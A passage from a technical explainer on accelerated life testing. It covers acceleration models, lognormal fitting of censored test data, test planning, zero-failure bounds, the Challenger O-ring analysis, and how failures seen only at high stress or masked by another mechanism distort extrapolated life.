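*A Review on Gate Oxide Failure Mechanisms of Silicon Carbide Semiconductor Devices* (Li, Shekhar and colleagues, 2024) still calls the choice between the E and 1/E models unresolved. It covers silicon carbide transistors, which are used in power electronics and also have a gate oxide of silicon dioxide. Neither model explains all the results in the review. The E model cannot explain why reversing the voltage changes an oxide's life. The 1/E model depends on holes, but hardly any form at normal operating fields. In one experiment, injecting different quantities of holes into oxides beforehand made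 no difference to when the oxides broke down.

Li and colleagues also compare three sets of measurements in which γ, a constant in the E model, falls as the field falls. In one set it drops from 9.99 to 4.126 per MV/cm. An engineer who measured only at high fields and extended the line to lower ones would overestimate life by a factor of about 350 for every MV/cm of extrapolation. The 1/E model would increase the error, because its curve gets steeper at lower fields while the measured curve gets flatter. The E model predicts the shortest life of the four formulas in the table, but it would still have overestimated the life of these devices.

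Li and colleagues attribute the change in γ to a change in how the oxide breaks down. At high fields, fast electrons create holes that become trapped in the film and strengthen the field there, while at lower fields the direct breaking of bonds dominates. Some researchers therefore combine the two models by adding the rates of damage:

1/L = 1/L_E + 1/L_(1/E)

The process that would destroy the oxide sooner then largely determines its life. To predict life with this formula, engineers need data from fields low enough for the effect of the bond-breaking process to be visible, and tests at such low fields take the longest.

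### Two stresses at once

Many tests raise two stresses together, so that neither has to go as high. If heat and voltage act independently, engineers multiply the Arrhenius factor by the power-law factor:

AF = exp[Ea(11605/T_use − 11605/T_test)] × (V_test/V_use)ⁿ

*Life Estimation of HVDC Cable Insulation under Load Cycles* (2025) applies such a model to plastic-insulated cables that carry high-voltage direct current. It calculates how much of its life each layer of insulation loses as the load rises and falls during a standard qualification test. The worst-affected layer, 70 percent of the way through the insulation, loses at most 13 percent of its life, so the cable should pass. Simpler models of how charge moves through the plastic put the weakest point at the inner or outer edge instead.

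When the stresses do not act independently, engineers can add an interaction term, which lets the effect of one depend on the level of the other. Adding this term can make extrapolation unreliable. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at two currents and six temperatures, in which an interaction term improved the fit at the high stress levels. But when extended to normal use, the same equation predicted that the diodes would fail sooner than in the test.

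Three combined or related formulas are common enough in electronics to have names.

**Black's equation** describes electromigration, the movement of metal atoms along a chip's wiring, in terms of current and heat:

L = A J^(−N) exp(Ea/kT)

J is the current density (current per unit of cross-section). Blish and Durrant give N = 2 when most of the life passes before a gap starts to form and N = 1 when most of it passes while the gap grows. They also subtract from J a critical value below which the wire does not fail. With N = 2 and Ea = 0.8 eV, a chip in an office computer at 50 °C would last about 18 times as long as the same chip in a laptop at 80 °C if it carried 20 percent less current, mostly because of the lower temperature. A high test current also heats the wire. Engineers who overlook this attribute the effect of the heat to the current, obtain an N well above 2 and overestimate life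 at normal currents.

**Peck's relation** does the same for humidity and heat, and engineers use it mainly for corrosion:

L = A RH^(−N) exp(Ea/kT)

RH is the relative humidity, and N is about 2.7 for aluminium on chips. Blish and Durrant compare a test chamber at 130 °C and 85 percent humidity with the inside of an office computer at 50 °C and 10 percent. With an activation energy of 0.75 eV, heat shortens life by a factor of 210 and humidity by a factor of 323, or about 68,000 together. The humidity factor is less certain because there were few data below 85 percent humidity. A rival formula, in which life falls exponentially with humidity, had done better in a comparison of four models. With the constants from that comparison, it gives a humidity factor between about 8,000 and 77,000. Blish and Durrant concede that the choice among such models is largely a matter of personal preference.

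**The Coffin-Manson relation** gives the number of temperature cycles a part survives before it cracks:

N_f = A/(ΔT)^B

ΔT is the size of each temperature swing. The relation began as an empirical description of failures in the hot parts of jet engines. Escobar and Meeker quote exponents of about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic that encloses chips. If the temperature swings by 100 °C in the test and 25 °C in use, the acceleration factor is 16 for such a metal and 1,024 for the plastic. Blish and Durrant recommend subtracting the part of each swing that the material absorbs elastically, without permanent damage. If the material absorbed 15 °C of each swing this way, the factor for the metal would rise from 16 to 72.

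Coffin-Manson is an inverse power law in which the stress is the size of the temperature swing. It doesn't account for how fast the temperature changes. ReliaSoft illustrates this limitation with a paper clip test. Engineers bend clips back and forth through 90 and 180 degrees until they break, then use the results to predict how many would survive 30 bends of 45 degrees. The prediction is valid only if they bend the clips at the same speed at all three angles, because otherwise the effect of speed would be mistaken for the effect of angle.

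## From test results to a claim about normal use

The Arrhenius relation and the inverse power law describe how typical life changes with stress, but a manufacturer usually needs figures such as how many units will fail under warranty. To predict this, engineers need the spread of lives as well as the typical life. They must estimate both from a test in which many units never failed, then calculate how wrong the result could be.

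### Fitting a model to Device-A

Engineers tested Device-A for 5,000 hours to find out whether it would meet its failure-rate target over 10,000 and 30,000 hours at 10 °C. The test is a standard teaching example. JMP's *Example of an Arrhenius Accelerated Failure Lognormal Model* (2026), part of the statistics program's manual, has readers estimate survival at those two ages.

The calculation starts with the choice of a life distribution. For Device-A, Escobar and Meeker use the lognormal, in which the logarithm of life follows the normal bell curve. Its mean, μ, is the logarithm of the median life, and its standard deviation, σ, is the shape parameter. The share of units that have failed by time t is

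F(t) = Φ[(ln t − μ)/σ]

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

The Weibull distribution often fits the same data about as well as the lognormal, but it can give very different times for the earliest failures. For example, a lognormal with σ = 0.98 and a Weibull with a shape parameter of 1.5 and the same median also agree on when 10 percent of units will have failed. Between 10 and 50 percent, their times differ by no more than 8 percent. But under the Weibull, 0.1 percent of units will have failed 3.8 times sooner. A test of 100 units can't show which distribution is right, because it contains no failures that early.

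Next, the engineers let typical life follow the life-stress relation. For temperature this is the same Arrhenius line as before, with μ in place of ln L and β₀ in place of ln C:

μ = β₀ + Ea × (11605/T)

They assume that σ is the same at every temperature. That leaves three unknown constants for the whole data set: β₀, Ea and σ.

Engineers estimate the model's constants by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. A unit that failed at 1,298 hours contributes the probability density at that time, while one still working at 5,000 hours contributes the probability of lasting longer than that. The likelihood is the product of these contributions, and a computer searches for the constants that make it largest.

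The survivors strongly influence the estimate. Suppose the median life at 40 °C were 5,000 hours. Each unit would then have an even chance of outlasting the test, and the chance that 90 particular units all did so would be about 1 in 10²⁷. With a median of 18,000 hours, that chance would be about 1 in 8,000. The search therefore moves towards the longer life, even though none of those 90 units failed during the test.

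ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius-Lognormal Model* lists every failure time along with the estimates from Meeker and Escobar's 1998 textbook. The estimates are 0.628 eV for the activation energy, −13.469 for β₀ and 0.98 for σ. At 10 °C, 11605/T is 40.985, so μ is 12.27 and the median life is about 212,000 hours, or 24 years. At 30,000 hours, F(t) is Φ(−2.0), so about 2.3 percent of units will have failed by then, compared with 0.09 percent by 10,000 hours.

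The table compares the fitted model with the test results. The intervals are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the same data.

| Temperature | Failed by 5,000 hours | Failures implied by the model | Median life (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 14 of 15 | 13.7 | 1,290 | 830 to 2,010 |
| 60 °C | 9 of 20 | 10.9 | 4,460 | 3,280 to 6,070 |
| 40 °C | 10 of 100 | 9.5 | 18,000 | 11,200 to 29,100 |
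| 10 °C | 0 of 30 | 0.002 | 212,000 | 74,000 to 608,000 |

The model fits well at the three higher temperatures. It also agrees with the result at 10 °C, where all 30 units survived the test, but this is weak support. Even if the median life at 10 °C were ten times shorter than estimated, all 30 would still have survived about one time in nine. The estimate for normal use therefore comes almost entirely from the 135 units tested at the higher temperatures.

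Leaving out the survivors because they have no failure time to plot makes the estimated life at 10 °C much too short. The ten units that failed at 40 °C had a median life of 3,287 hours, and the 14 that failed at 80 °C had a median of about 1,040. A line through those two points gives an activation energy of only 0.27 eV and a median life at 10 °C of about 9,700 hours, 22 times shorter than the estimate from the full data. At 40 °C, 90 percent of the units survived, compared with 7 percent at 80 °C, so dropping the survivors shortens the apparent life much more at 40 °C and flattens the line.

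### Assuming the same spread at every stress

Engineers hold the shape parameter constant mainly because they have too little data to measure the spread of lives at low stress. Nothing failed at 10 °C, and at 40 °C they saw only the earliest tenth of the failures. With a constant σ, they can use the spread they saw at high stress and apply a single acceleration factor to every unit. For Device-A, that factor is 164 between 80 and 10 °C.

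If the spread is wider at low stress, early failures will come sooner than the model predicts. Suppose σ were 1.3 at 10 °C instead of 0.98, with the same median. The share of Device-A units failing by 30,000 hours would rise from 2.3 to 6.6 percent, and the share failing by 10,000 hours from 0.09 to 0.94 percent. The acceleration factor would still be 164 for the median unit, but only about 78 for the first 1 percent to fail.

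*Optimum Accelerated Life Tests with a Nonconstant Scale Parameter* (1994) calls a constant spread, σ, inappropriate for many applications, including metal fatigue and certain electronic components. In fatigue tests, the lives of metal specimens typically vary more at low loads than at high ones. Escobar and Meeker describe superalloy fatigue data that showed this pattern, though the statistical evidence for it was not strong. They still consider it reasonable to let σ vary with the load, because assuming a constant σ could lead to overestimating life at low loads.

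That advice is unusual, because statisticians normally leave a term out of a model unless the data clearly support it. Here, leaving out a necessary term is the worse error because it can make the product look safer than it is, while including an unnecessary one makes the estimate less precise. Tests for a constant shape parameter can compare the stress levels at which units failed, but they can't show whether the parameter has the same value at the use level.

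### How the error grows with distance

The Device-A intervals get wider towards the use level. At 60 °C, in the middle of the temperature range where units failed, the upper end of the interval is 1.8 times the lower end, and at 10 °C it is more than 8 times the lower end.

A simpler test shows where this comes from. Suppose engineers divide their units equally between two stress levels and wait for all of them to fail. Let y₁ be the average log life at the lower test level and y₂ the average at the higher one. The engineers draw a line through the two averages and extend it to the use level. Let d be the distance from the lower test level to the use level, divided by the gap between the two test levels. (For temperature, both distances are on the 1/T scale.) The estimate of log life in use is then

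y₁ + d(y₁ − y₂) = (1 + d)y₁ − dy₂

The two averages have independent errors with the same variance, s². When independent errors are added or subtracted, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. The variance of the estimate is therefore

[(1 + d)² + d²] s²

At the lower test level, d is 0 and the variance is s². The variance rises to 5s² at d = 1 and 13s² at d = 2. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so at d = 2 it is 3.6 times its value at the lower test level. For the power element, tested at 100 and 120 °C and used at 50 °C, d is about 3 and the standard error is five times its value at the lower test level.

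These errors are on a logarithmic scale, so they multiply or divide the estimated life. If the standard error at the lower test level is 0.1, a 95 percent interval there runs from the estimate divided by 1.2 to the estimate times 1.2. At d = 2, that factor grows from 1.2 to 2.0. The engineers would need to test 13 times as many units to bring it back to 1.2.

An interval calculated this way accounts only for chance in which units were tested. Liley (2015), in *An Overview of Accelerated Life Testing*, works through Wayne Nelson's data on motor insulation with a design temperature of 130 °C. The data cover ten samples at each of four temperatures from 150 to 220 °C. None of the ten at 150 °C failed in 8,064 hours, and only 17 of the 40 samples failed overall. The estimated median life at 130 °C is about 34,200 hours, or nearly four years, with a 95 percent interval from 18,400 to 63,900 hours.

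Liley warns that such intervals leave out uncertainty about the model, and recommends repeating the calculation with other models to see how much the answer changes. This omitted uncertainty can be larger than the uncertainty the intervals include. For the generator insulation, four formulas agreed across the tested range but differed by a factor of 13 at the use level. Testing more units narrows the interval around each formula's answer, but it does much less to show which formula is right unless the extra units are tested at lower stress.

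### Where to put the test units

Engineers can also use the variance formula to plan a better test. Suppose the use level is at 0 on some scale and the test levels are at 2 and 3, so d = 2. Moving the lower test level from 2 to 1 halves its distance to the use level and doubles the gap between the test levels. This reduces d to 0.5, and the standard error at the use level falls from 3.6s to 1.6s.

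That assumes all the units fail, and fewer will at lower stress. ReliaWiki's *Accelerated Life Test Plans* describes the choice of stress level as a compromise, because higher stress produces more failures and so more precise estimates, but requires more extrapolation. Engineers make up for the shortage of failures at low stress by testing more units there. A Device-A unit had about a one in ten chance of failing within 5,000 hours at 40 °C and a nine in ten chance at 80 °C, so ten failures take about 100 units at 40 °C and only 11 at 80 °C. The engineers divided the heated units in much the same way.

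Another, weaker reason to test more units at the low level is that its average has the larger weight in the estimate (1 + d)y₁ − dy₂, so its precision matters more. If every unit fails, the best share to test there is (1 + d)/(1 + 2d), or 60 percent at d = 2. This reduces the standard error by only 2 percent compared with an equal split, so engineers put more units at the low level mainly because they expect too few failures there.

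With two stress levels, a straight line always fits perfectly, whatever the true relation. A third level between them gives engineers a chance to notice a bend, and ReliaWiki describes plans with more levels as more robust for this reason. But if the line really is straight and all the units fail, dividing them equally among three evenly spaced levels instead of two makes the standard error at d = 2 about 22 percent larger. Most engineers accept this because a bend they fail to notice can cause a far larger error. However, a bend has to be fairly sharp and start within the tested range to show up.

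ReliaSoft describes a widely used plan by Meeker and the statistician Gerald Hahn, which divides the units among the low, middle and high stress levels in the ratio 4:2:1. Liley gives similar advice. The highest stress should stay within a plausible range of normal operation, the middle one should be well below it but still make at least 10 percent of the units fail, and the lowest should be as close to normal use as possible.

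### When nothing fails

In tests of many electronic components, nothing fails even at high stress. Engineers then can't estimate a median life or an activation energy, but they can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

Suppose a chip maker runs 231 devices for 1,000 hours at 125 °C and all of them survive. The usual calculation assumes a constant failure rate, λ, so only the total of 231,000 device-hours matters. The probability of seeing no failures is then exp(−231,000λ). This probability is 40 percent when λ is 0.916/231,000 per hour, or 3,967 failures per billion device-hours. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one failure would have exceeded 60 percent, so this rate is called an upper bound with 60 percent confidence.

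Sixty percent confidence is a low standard of proof. If the true failure rate were equal to the upper bound, two tests in five would still finish without a failure. At 95 percent confidence, the bound would be 3.3 times as high. Vigrass's *Calculation of Semiconductor Failure Rates*, an article on the chip maker Intersil's methods, reports that the industry generally publishes failure rates at 60 percent confidence and 55 °C, though buyers for critical systems sometimes specify 90 or 95 percent confidence.

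The chip maker converts the bound to 55 °C by dividing it by an Arrhenius acceleration factor. Calculating this factor requires an activation energy, which can't be estimated from a test without failures.

| Assumed activation energy | Acceleration factor | Bound at 55 °C (failures per billion device-hours) | Use represented by 1,000 test hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12.0 | 330 | 1.4 years |
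| 0.7 eV | 77.7 | 51 | 8.9 years |
| 1.0 eV | 502 | 8 | 57 years |

The same test can support a claimed failure rate of 330 or 8 per billion device-hours, depending on whether the maker assumes an activation energy of 0.4 or 1.0 eV, a value that has to come from outside the test. Over ten years of continuous use, nearly 3 percent of devices would fail at the higher rate and 0.07 percent at the lower. Raising the confidence level from 60 to 95 percent changes the claimed rate much less than this choice of activation energy does.

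The activation energy also determines how much of the product's life the test covers. If the activation energy is 0.4 eV, the test is equivalent to only 1.4 years of use for each device. It would not have revealed a mechanism that starts to wear devices out after five years, and assuming a constant failure rate would hide the fact that the test did not cover that period.

Vigrass reports that Intersil assumed an activation energy of 1.0 eV when no device failed and 0.7 eV when one failed by an unknown mechanism. Under these defaults, the test without failures would give a bound of 8 failures per billion device-hours, the most favourable figure in the table. If one of the 231 devices had failed for an unknown reason, the bound would have been about 113, or 14 times as high. The failure would account for a factor of only 2.2, and the lower activation energy for a factor of 6.5. The absence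 of failures is no evidence that the activation energy is high. Heat may hardly accelerate the mechanism that eventually destroys the devices in service, in which case a hot test is a poor way to find it.

When a test produces failures, the ones that heat accelerates least can dominate the result. In an example from Vigrass, two of 600 parts fail during testing at 150 °C for up to 3,000 hours. One fails because of a flaw in the photoresist (a light-sensitive coating used to pattern chips), which has an activation energy of 0.7 eV and an acceleration factor of 148. The other fails because of an oxide defect, which has an activation energy of 0.3 eV and an acceleration factor of 8.5. The upper bound on the failure rate at 55 °C is 107 failures per billion device-hours at 60 percent confidence, and the oxide defect accounts for about 95 percent of it.

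An assumed activation energy can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius-Lognormal Model for Interval Data with Activation Energy* describes a test of 250 chips at five temperatures from 150 to 300 °C, in which chips failed only at 250 and 300 °C. With the activation energy fixed at 0.8 eV, the confidence interval at the use temperature of 100 °C is very narrow because the calculation treats the slope of the line as known exactly. If the activation energy were actually 0.7 eV, the life at 100 °C extrapolated from the 250 °C failures would be 2.4 times shorter, and the interval does not account for that possibility.

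### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. As in accelerated testing, the engineers had to predict failures under conditions outside the range of their data, but they were extrapolating from milder conditions to harsher ones. The forecast for the launch was 31 °F (−1 °C), and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53 °F (12 °C).

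On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, staff from NASA and from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, spent three hours on a conference call about the cold. Cherry reprints an account of the call in *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout. The participants had a chart that plotted O-ring damage against temperature. It showed only the seven earlier flights on which heat had damaged O-rings in the joints between booster segments, because whoever prepared it believed the undamaged flights contained no information about temperature. The points formed a U, with the most damage at 53 °F and the next most at 75 °F, and the participants concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

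The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident put the undamaged flights back in the chart. All four flights at 63 °F or below had damage, but only three of the 20 at 66 °F or above did. (The 20 apparently include a flight whose boosters sank before inspection. *Case study*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, lists 19.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 1 in 253. The undamaged flights matter for the same reason as the surviving units in the Device-A test. Without them, the chart could show how bad the damage was, but not how often it occurred at each temperature.

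In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, a reanalysis that used only data available before the Challenger launch. They fitted a curve for the probability of O-ring damage at each temperature and found strong evidence that cold increased it. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31 °F, and that waiting for 60 °F would have reduced it to about 2 percent. They also calculated a probability distribution for the risk at 31 °F, with a median of at least 13 percent and a mean of at least 16 percent, so much higher risks were also possible.

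The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, part of an audit of shuttle safety after the accident, shows how much of such an estimate depends on extrapolation. The audit committee modelled p, the probability that hot gas would erode the main O-ring in a given joint, as

ln[p/(1 − p)] = 8.3 − 0.17t

where t is the temperature in °F. The formula gives a probability of about 1 percent at 75 °F, 33 percent at 53 °F and 95 percent at 31 °F. The 90 percent interval at 31 °F runs from 50 to 100 percent, so the data left little doubt that erosion was likely but a good deal about how likely.

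Erosion alone would not destroy the shuttle, because each joint had a backup O-ring. Gas also had to blow past the main ring and erode the backup, which then had to fail. The committee could estimate the earlier steps from past flights, but no eroded backup ring had ever failed, so it left the probability of that last step for engineers to judge. If they put it at 25 percent, the 90 percent interval for the probability of a joint failure during the flight ran from 1 to 12 percent. As with the chips that all survived, this estimate depended on a number that could not be estimated from the data.

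Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, object to any use of fitted curves like these outside the temperature range of the data. The earlier flights had launched at 53 to 81 °F, so 31 °F is 22 degrees colder than the coldest of them. They propose a model in which experts judge how strong the temperature effect is likely to be in the cold, and which gives a separate probability of damage for each strength. The model still relies on judgement, but makes that reliance explicit. The engineers who knew the rubber had physical reasons to expect trouble, since cold O-rings are harder and take longer to seat.

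The launch decision did not require a precise probability at 31 °F. During the call, some participants recommended waiting until the temperature rose above 53 °F, because the flight at that temperature had the most damaged O-rings. Waiting would have kept the launch within the range of past experience, but in the end Thiokol recommended launching on schedule.

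## Failures that occur only at high stress

A test harsh enough to finish quickly can cause failures that would not occur in normal use. Some of the mechanisms behind these failures start only above a threshold, such as the melting point of solder. Others operate at any temperature but speed up far more with heat than the mechanism that limits life in service.

Suppose the power element from the earlier example had one failure mechanism with an activation energy of 0.5 eV and another with 1.5 eV. Going from 50 to 120 °C would speed up the first by a factor of 24.5 and the second by a factor of nearly 15,000. If the second took 600 times as long as the first to cause failure at 50 °C, customers would never see it, but at 120 °C it would destroy units about as soon as the first.

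### How the extra failures tilt the line

Extra failures at the highest stress shorten life there and leave the lower levels unchanged. If engineers fit the slope of the line relating life to stress from their data, these failures make the product look better rather than worse, because the line becomes steeper and gives a longer life when extended to the use level.

With two test levels, the estimated log life in use is (1 + d)y₁ − dy₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the average log lives at the lower and higher levels. Because y₂ has a minus sign, a new mechanism that halves life at the higher level multiplies the estimated life in use by 2ᵈ. For the power element tested at 100 and 120 °C, d is about 3, so the estimate would be about eight times too long. In the conference slides *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, Meeker (2016) likewise warns that unrecognised new failure modes at high stress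 lead to overly optimistic conclusions.

By contrast, failures that occur only at high stress lead engineers to underestimate life if they assume the acceleration factor instead of measuring it. If they test only at 120 °C and multiply the measured life by a handbook factor, a mechanism that halves life in the test also halves the estimated life in normal use.

### The mylar-polyurethane insulation

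In 1989 G. Kalkanis and E. Rosso published a test of insulation for high-performance electromagnets, a laminate of mylar (a polyester film) and polyurethane. The data set's documentation, *mylarpoly*, gives the time to breakdown in minutes for 46 specimens at 100.3, 122.4, 157.1, 219.0 and 361.4 kilovolts per millimetre (kV/mm). The test was meant to estimate life at the magnets' operating voltages, which Escobar and Meeker take to be 50 kV/mm.

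At the four lower levels, the results follow the inverse power law fairly closely. ReliaSoft's *Inverse Power Law (IPL)-Lognormal Model* lists the 36 failure times at those levels, although it labels the minutes as hours. A fit to these times gives an exponent of 4.3 and a median life at 50 kV/mm of about 45,000 minutes, or 31 days. The same fit predicts a median of about 9 minutes at 361.4 kV/mm, but the ten specimens tested there typically lasted only about one minute.

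Escobar and Meeker left those ten out because they thought a new failure mode had clearly appeared. Insulation engineers had suggested to them that the likely cause was heat, which built up at the highest voltage but was unimportant at lower ones. A small current leaks through any insulation and warms it. If the resistance stays constant, the heat grows with the square of the voltage, so 361.4 kV/mm produces 2.7 times as much heat as 219 kV/mm and 52 times as much as 50 kV/mm. Insulation usually conducts better when hot, so more current flows and produces still more heat. A guide to Mylar from the supplier JBC reports that in short tests the film begins to melt before it breaks down. This only weakly supports the heat explanation, because those tests used alternating voltage and the electromagnet insulation was tested with direct voltage.

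Keeping the ten specimens raises the exponent to about 6 and the estimated median life at 50 kV/mm to roughly 250,000 minutes, nearly six months. It also makes the estimate look more precise, because the extra specimens widen the tested range. For the same spread of lives, the standard error at 50 kV/mm falls by about 30 percent.

However, the wrong formula can also produce a bend in the data, so a bend does not prove that there is a new mechanism. Suppose the logarithm of life falls linearly with voltage rather than with the logarithm of voltage (λ = 1 in the Box-Cox transformation). A fit to the four lower levels then predicts a median life of about 1.5 minutes at 361.4 kV/mm, close to the observed median, without any new mechanism. This exponential formula also fits those four levels almost as well as the power law does.

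| Formula | Data used | Median life at 50 kV/mm |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Four lower levels | 45,000 minutes (31 days) |
| Power law | All five levels | about 250,000 minutes (nearly 6 months) |
| Exponential | Four lower levels | 7,500 minutes (5 days) |
| Exponential | All five levels | about 9,000 minutes (6 days) |

Even without the highest level, the power law gives a life five or six times longer than the exponential formula does, so dropping that level is less cautious than it looks. The reasons to prefer the power law are long experience with insulation and the engineers' opinion about heat, not the test data. Measuring the specimens' temperature would have given stronger evidence. Engineers could also have tested some specimens at 50 kV/mm, where half would fail within about a week under the exponential formula and about a month under the power law. Few accelerated tests allow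 this, because products rarely fail so soon at the use level.

### The light-emitting diodes

In the test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) mentioned earlier, trying to fit the bad data made the error worse. According to Meeker, engineers tested 50 LEDs at each of six combinations of temperature and current: 61, 94 and 114 °C at 30 milliamps (mA), and 77, 110 and 130 °C at 40 mA. In use, the LEDs would be cooler and carry 20 mA.

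The engineers defined failure as a drop in light output to 60 percent of its initial value. None of the LEDs failed during the test, so the engineers extrapolated each LED's decline to predict when it would fail. At 130 °C and 40 mA, the harshest combination, a new failure mode appeared. Escobar and Meeker report that the engineers' first attempts to use those data gave physically impossible estimates of life in normal use.

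An interaction term shows how this can happen. The formula with such a term is

ln L = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₁x₂

where x₁ is 11605/T and x₂ is the logarithm of the current. The slope of the Arrhenius line at a given current is β₁ + β₃x₂. Without the last term (β₃ = 0), the activation energy is the same at every current. With it, the activation energy changes steadily with the logarithm of the current.

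Early failures at 130 °C and 40 mA make life appear to fall more steeply with temperature at 40 mA than at 30 mA. Suppose the apparent activation energy is 0.6 eV at 40 mA and 0.3 eV at 30 mA. The interaction term fits both values, but extrapolating to 20 mA gives −0.12 eV, which would mean that cooling the LEDs shortens their life. The extrapolated value is negative whenever the activation energy at 40 mA is more than 1.7 times that at 30 mA.

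The predicted effect of current also reverses. On an Arrhenius plot, the lines for 30 and 40 mA have different slopes, so they cross. The formula predicts that LEDs at 40 mA fail sooner than LEDs at 30 mA at temperatures above the crossing, as they should, but last longer at temperatures below it.

A saddle point is the combination of temperature and current at which both effects are zero. As conditions become milder, predicted life rises up to the saddle point and then falls. The saddle point in the LED analysis lay outside the tested range, so a good fit to the test data did not reveal it.

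The engineers noticed the error because the prediction was absurd, but they might have missed a smaller distortion. If the apparent activation energy at 40 mA had been 0.45 eV, the formula would have given 0.09 eV at 20 mA, which is probably wrong but not impossible. Meeker shows that without the harshest combination or the interaction term, predicted life rises steadily as temperature and current fall.

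Engineers can also create an interaction by choosing the wrong variables. Suppose the logarithm of an insulator's life depends on its thickness and on the volts per millimetre across it, with no interaction between them. An extra kilovolt adds twice as much stress to a sheet 1 millimetre thick as to one 2 millimetres thick. If engineers use total voltage instead, its effect depends on thickness and they need an interaction term. Escobar and Meeker point out that corrosion tests have the same problem when engineers use vapour pressure instead of relative humidity. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list misunderstood interactions and extreme extrapolation among the pitfalls of accelerated testing.

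### Running a product too often

Heat can also build up when engineers raise only the rate of use, as with the toaster that never cools down between slices. Escobar and Meeker therefore require that each unit return to its steady state before the next cycle begins. If the rate still affects the number of cycles a unit survives, engineers often use a power rule:

AF = (test rate/use rate)ᵖ

If engineers run a product r times as often as its owner would, its time to failure shortens by a factor of r^p. When p is 1, the product survives the same number of cycles however often it runs. Overheating reduces that number, which makes p larger than 1. If p is 1.2 and engineers run the product 28 times as often, its life shortens by a factor of about 55. Engineers who assume a factor of 28 will then estimate only about half the true life.

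They can measure p by testing at two or more rates, but this correction can overestimate life in use. Below some rate the toaster cools completely between slices, and running it even less often doesn't make it any cooler. If all the test rates are too fast for it to cool completely, the measured p will be too large for slower rates.

Engineers have a strong incentive to speed up metal fatigue tests because parts may have to survive very large numbers of cycles. They usually test specimens at 10 to 50 cycles per second. Even at 50 cycles per second, a hundred million cycles take about three weeks. Faster cycling can heat the metal, and a hot specimen may slowly stretch under load (creep) as well as crack. Escobar and Meeker also mention a bearing test in which engineers worried that a different speed would change how the lubricant spread over the surface.

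Narendran (2014), in a presentation on testing LED lighting systems, warns that very fast on-off switching may instead produce no failures at all. One plausible reason is that the parts do not have time to heat up and cool down fully, so they expand and contract less than they would in use.

A test that makes a product look worse than it is can be expensive. In the case from Wayne Nelson mentioned earlier, engineers spent heavily to remove a failure that only the high stress of the test had caused. They had run an "elephant test", Nelson's name for a kind of qualitative test. It gave no estimate of the product's life, so they had no suspiciously low figure that might have made them question the test. Escobar and Meeker advise engineers to find the root cause of each such failure and judge whether it could occur in use before changing the design. If engineers wrongly dismiss a failure as an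 effect of the test, they leave a real weakness in the product.

### When engineers may discard data

Leaving out failures from a mechanism that occurs only at high stress can improve an estimate, as it did for the LEDs. But engineers who discard data that do not fit can get almost any answer they want. They need physical evidence that a different mechanism caused the failures, such as signs of melting in the failed parts or a measured rise in temperature. They could also repeat the test at the same voltage with better cooling. If the specimens then last as long as the line predicts, heat was probably the cause.

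A poor fit alone is weaker evidence. Applying Nelson's remark about suspect motor-insulation data to a new product would be circular, because no result could then count against the formula. Meeker advises engineers to understand why observations are anomalous before acting on them.

When engineers fit the slope, removing early failures at the highest stress usually shortens the estimated life in use, while removing them at the lowest stress lengthens it. A manufacturer hoping for a long life would have had a motive to keep the mylar data at 361.4 kV/mm and to find fault with a few early failures at 100.3 kV/mm. If engineers report estimates with and without the disputed data, readers can see how much the result depends on the decision to drop them.

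If engineers can identify which mechanism caused each unit to fail, they can keep the overheated units as censored observations for the original mechanism. For the mylar specimens, knowing that they lasted more than a minute would add almost no information about that mechanism, because the line from the lower stress levels already predicts that nearly all of them would.

Discarding the highest stress level does not guarantee that the next one is sound. Escobar and Meeker warn that test data usually have very little power to detect any but the most serious faults in a model. For the ten mylar specimens tested at 219 kV/mm, the 95 percent confidence interval for median life runs from about half the estimate to about twice it. Heat could have shortened their lives by a third without showing clearly in the data, which would make the estimated life at 50 kV/mm about 57 percent too long.

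## Failures that the test hides and use reveals

A masked mechanism is harder to detect than one that appears only at high stress, because it leaves engineers few or no failed units to examine. Another mechanism destroys the units first. The engineers measure how strongly stress accelerates the mechanism they can see, extrapolate to the use level, and predict a longer life than the product will reach.

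### Two mechanisms in one device

Suppose a device can fail by two mechanisms, A and B. Heat strongly accelerates A, which has an activation energy of 1.1 eV, but has much less effect on B, at 0.4 eV. At 150 °C, B runs at 5 percent of the rate of A. The two rates add, either because both processes contribute to the same damage or because each causes its own failures at a constant hazard. Typical life is then inversely proportional to the total rate R. With the rate of A at 150 °C set to 1,

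R = exp[−1.1(x − 27.43)] + 0.05 exp[−0.4(x − 27.43)]

where x is 11605/T and 27.43 is its value at 150 °C. Engineers test the device at 125, 150 and 175 °C, and a typical unit lasts 100 hours at 150 °C.

| Temperature | Rate of A | Rate of B | B's share of the total | Typical life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 °C | 5.38 | 0.092 | 1.7% | 19 hours |
| 150 °C | 1 | 0.05 | 4.8% | 100 hours |
| 125 °C | 0.15 | 0.025 | 14% | 598 hours |
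| 55 °C | 0.00016 | 0.0021 | 93% | 46,700 hours (5.3 years) |

A straight line through the three test results gives an activation energy of 1.06 eV, and all three lives are within about 2 percent of the line. If lives varied as much as Device-A's did, the engineers would have to test roughly 5,000 units at each temperature to have a 50 percent chance of detecting the bend. But at 55 °C the line predicts a life of 49 years, which is about nine times the true life.

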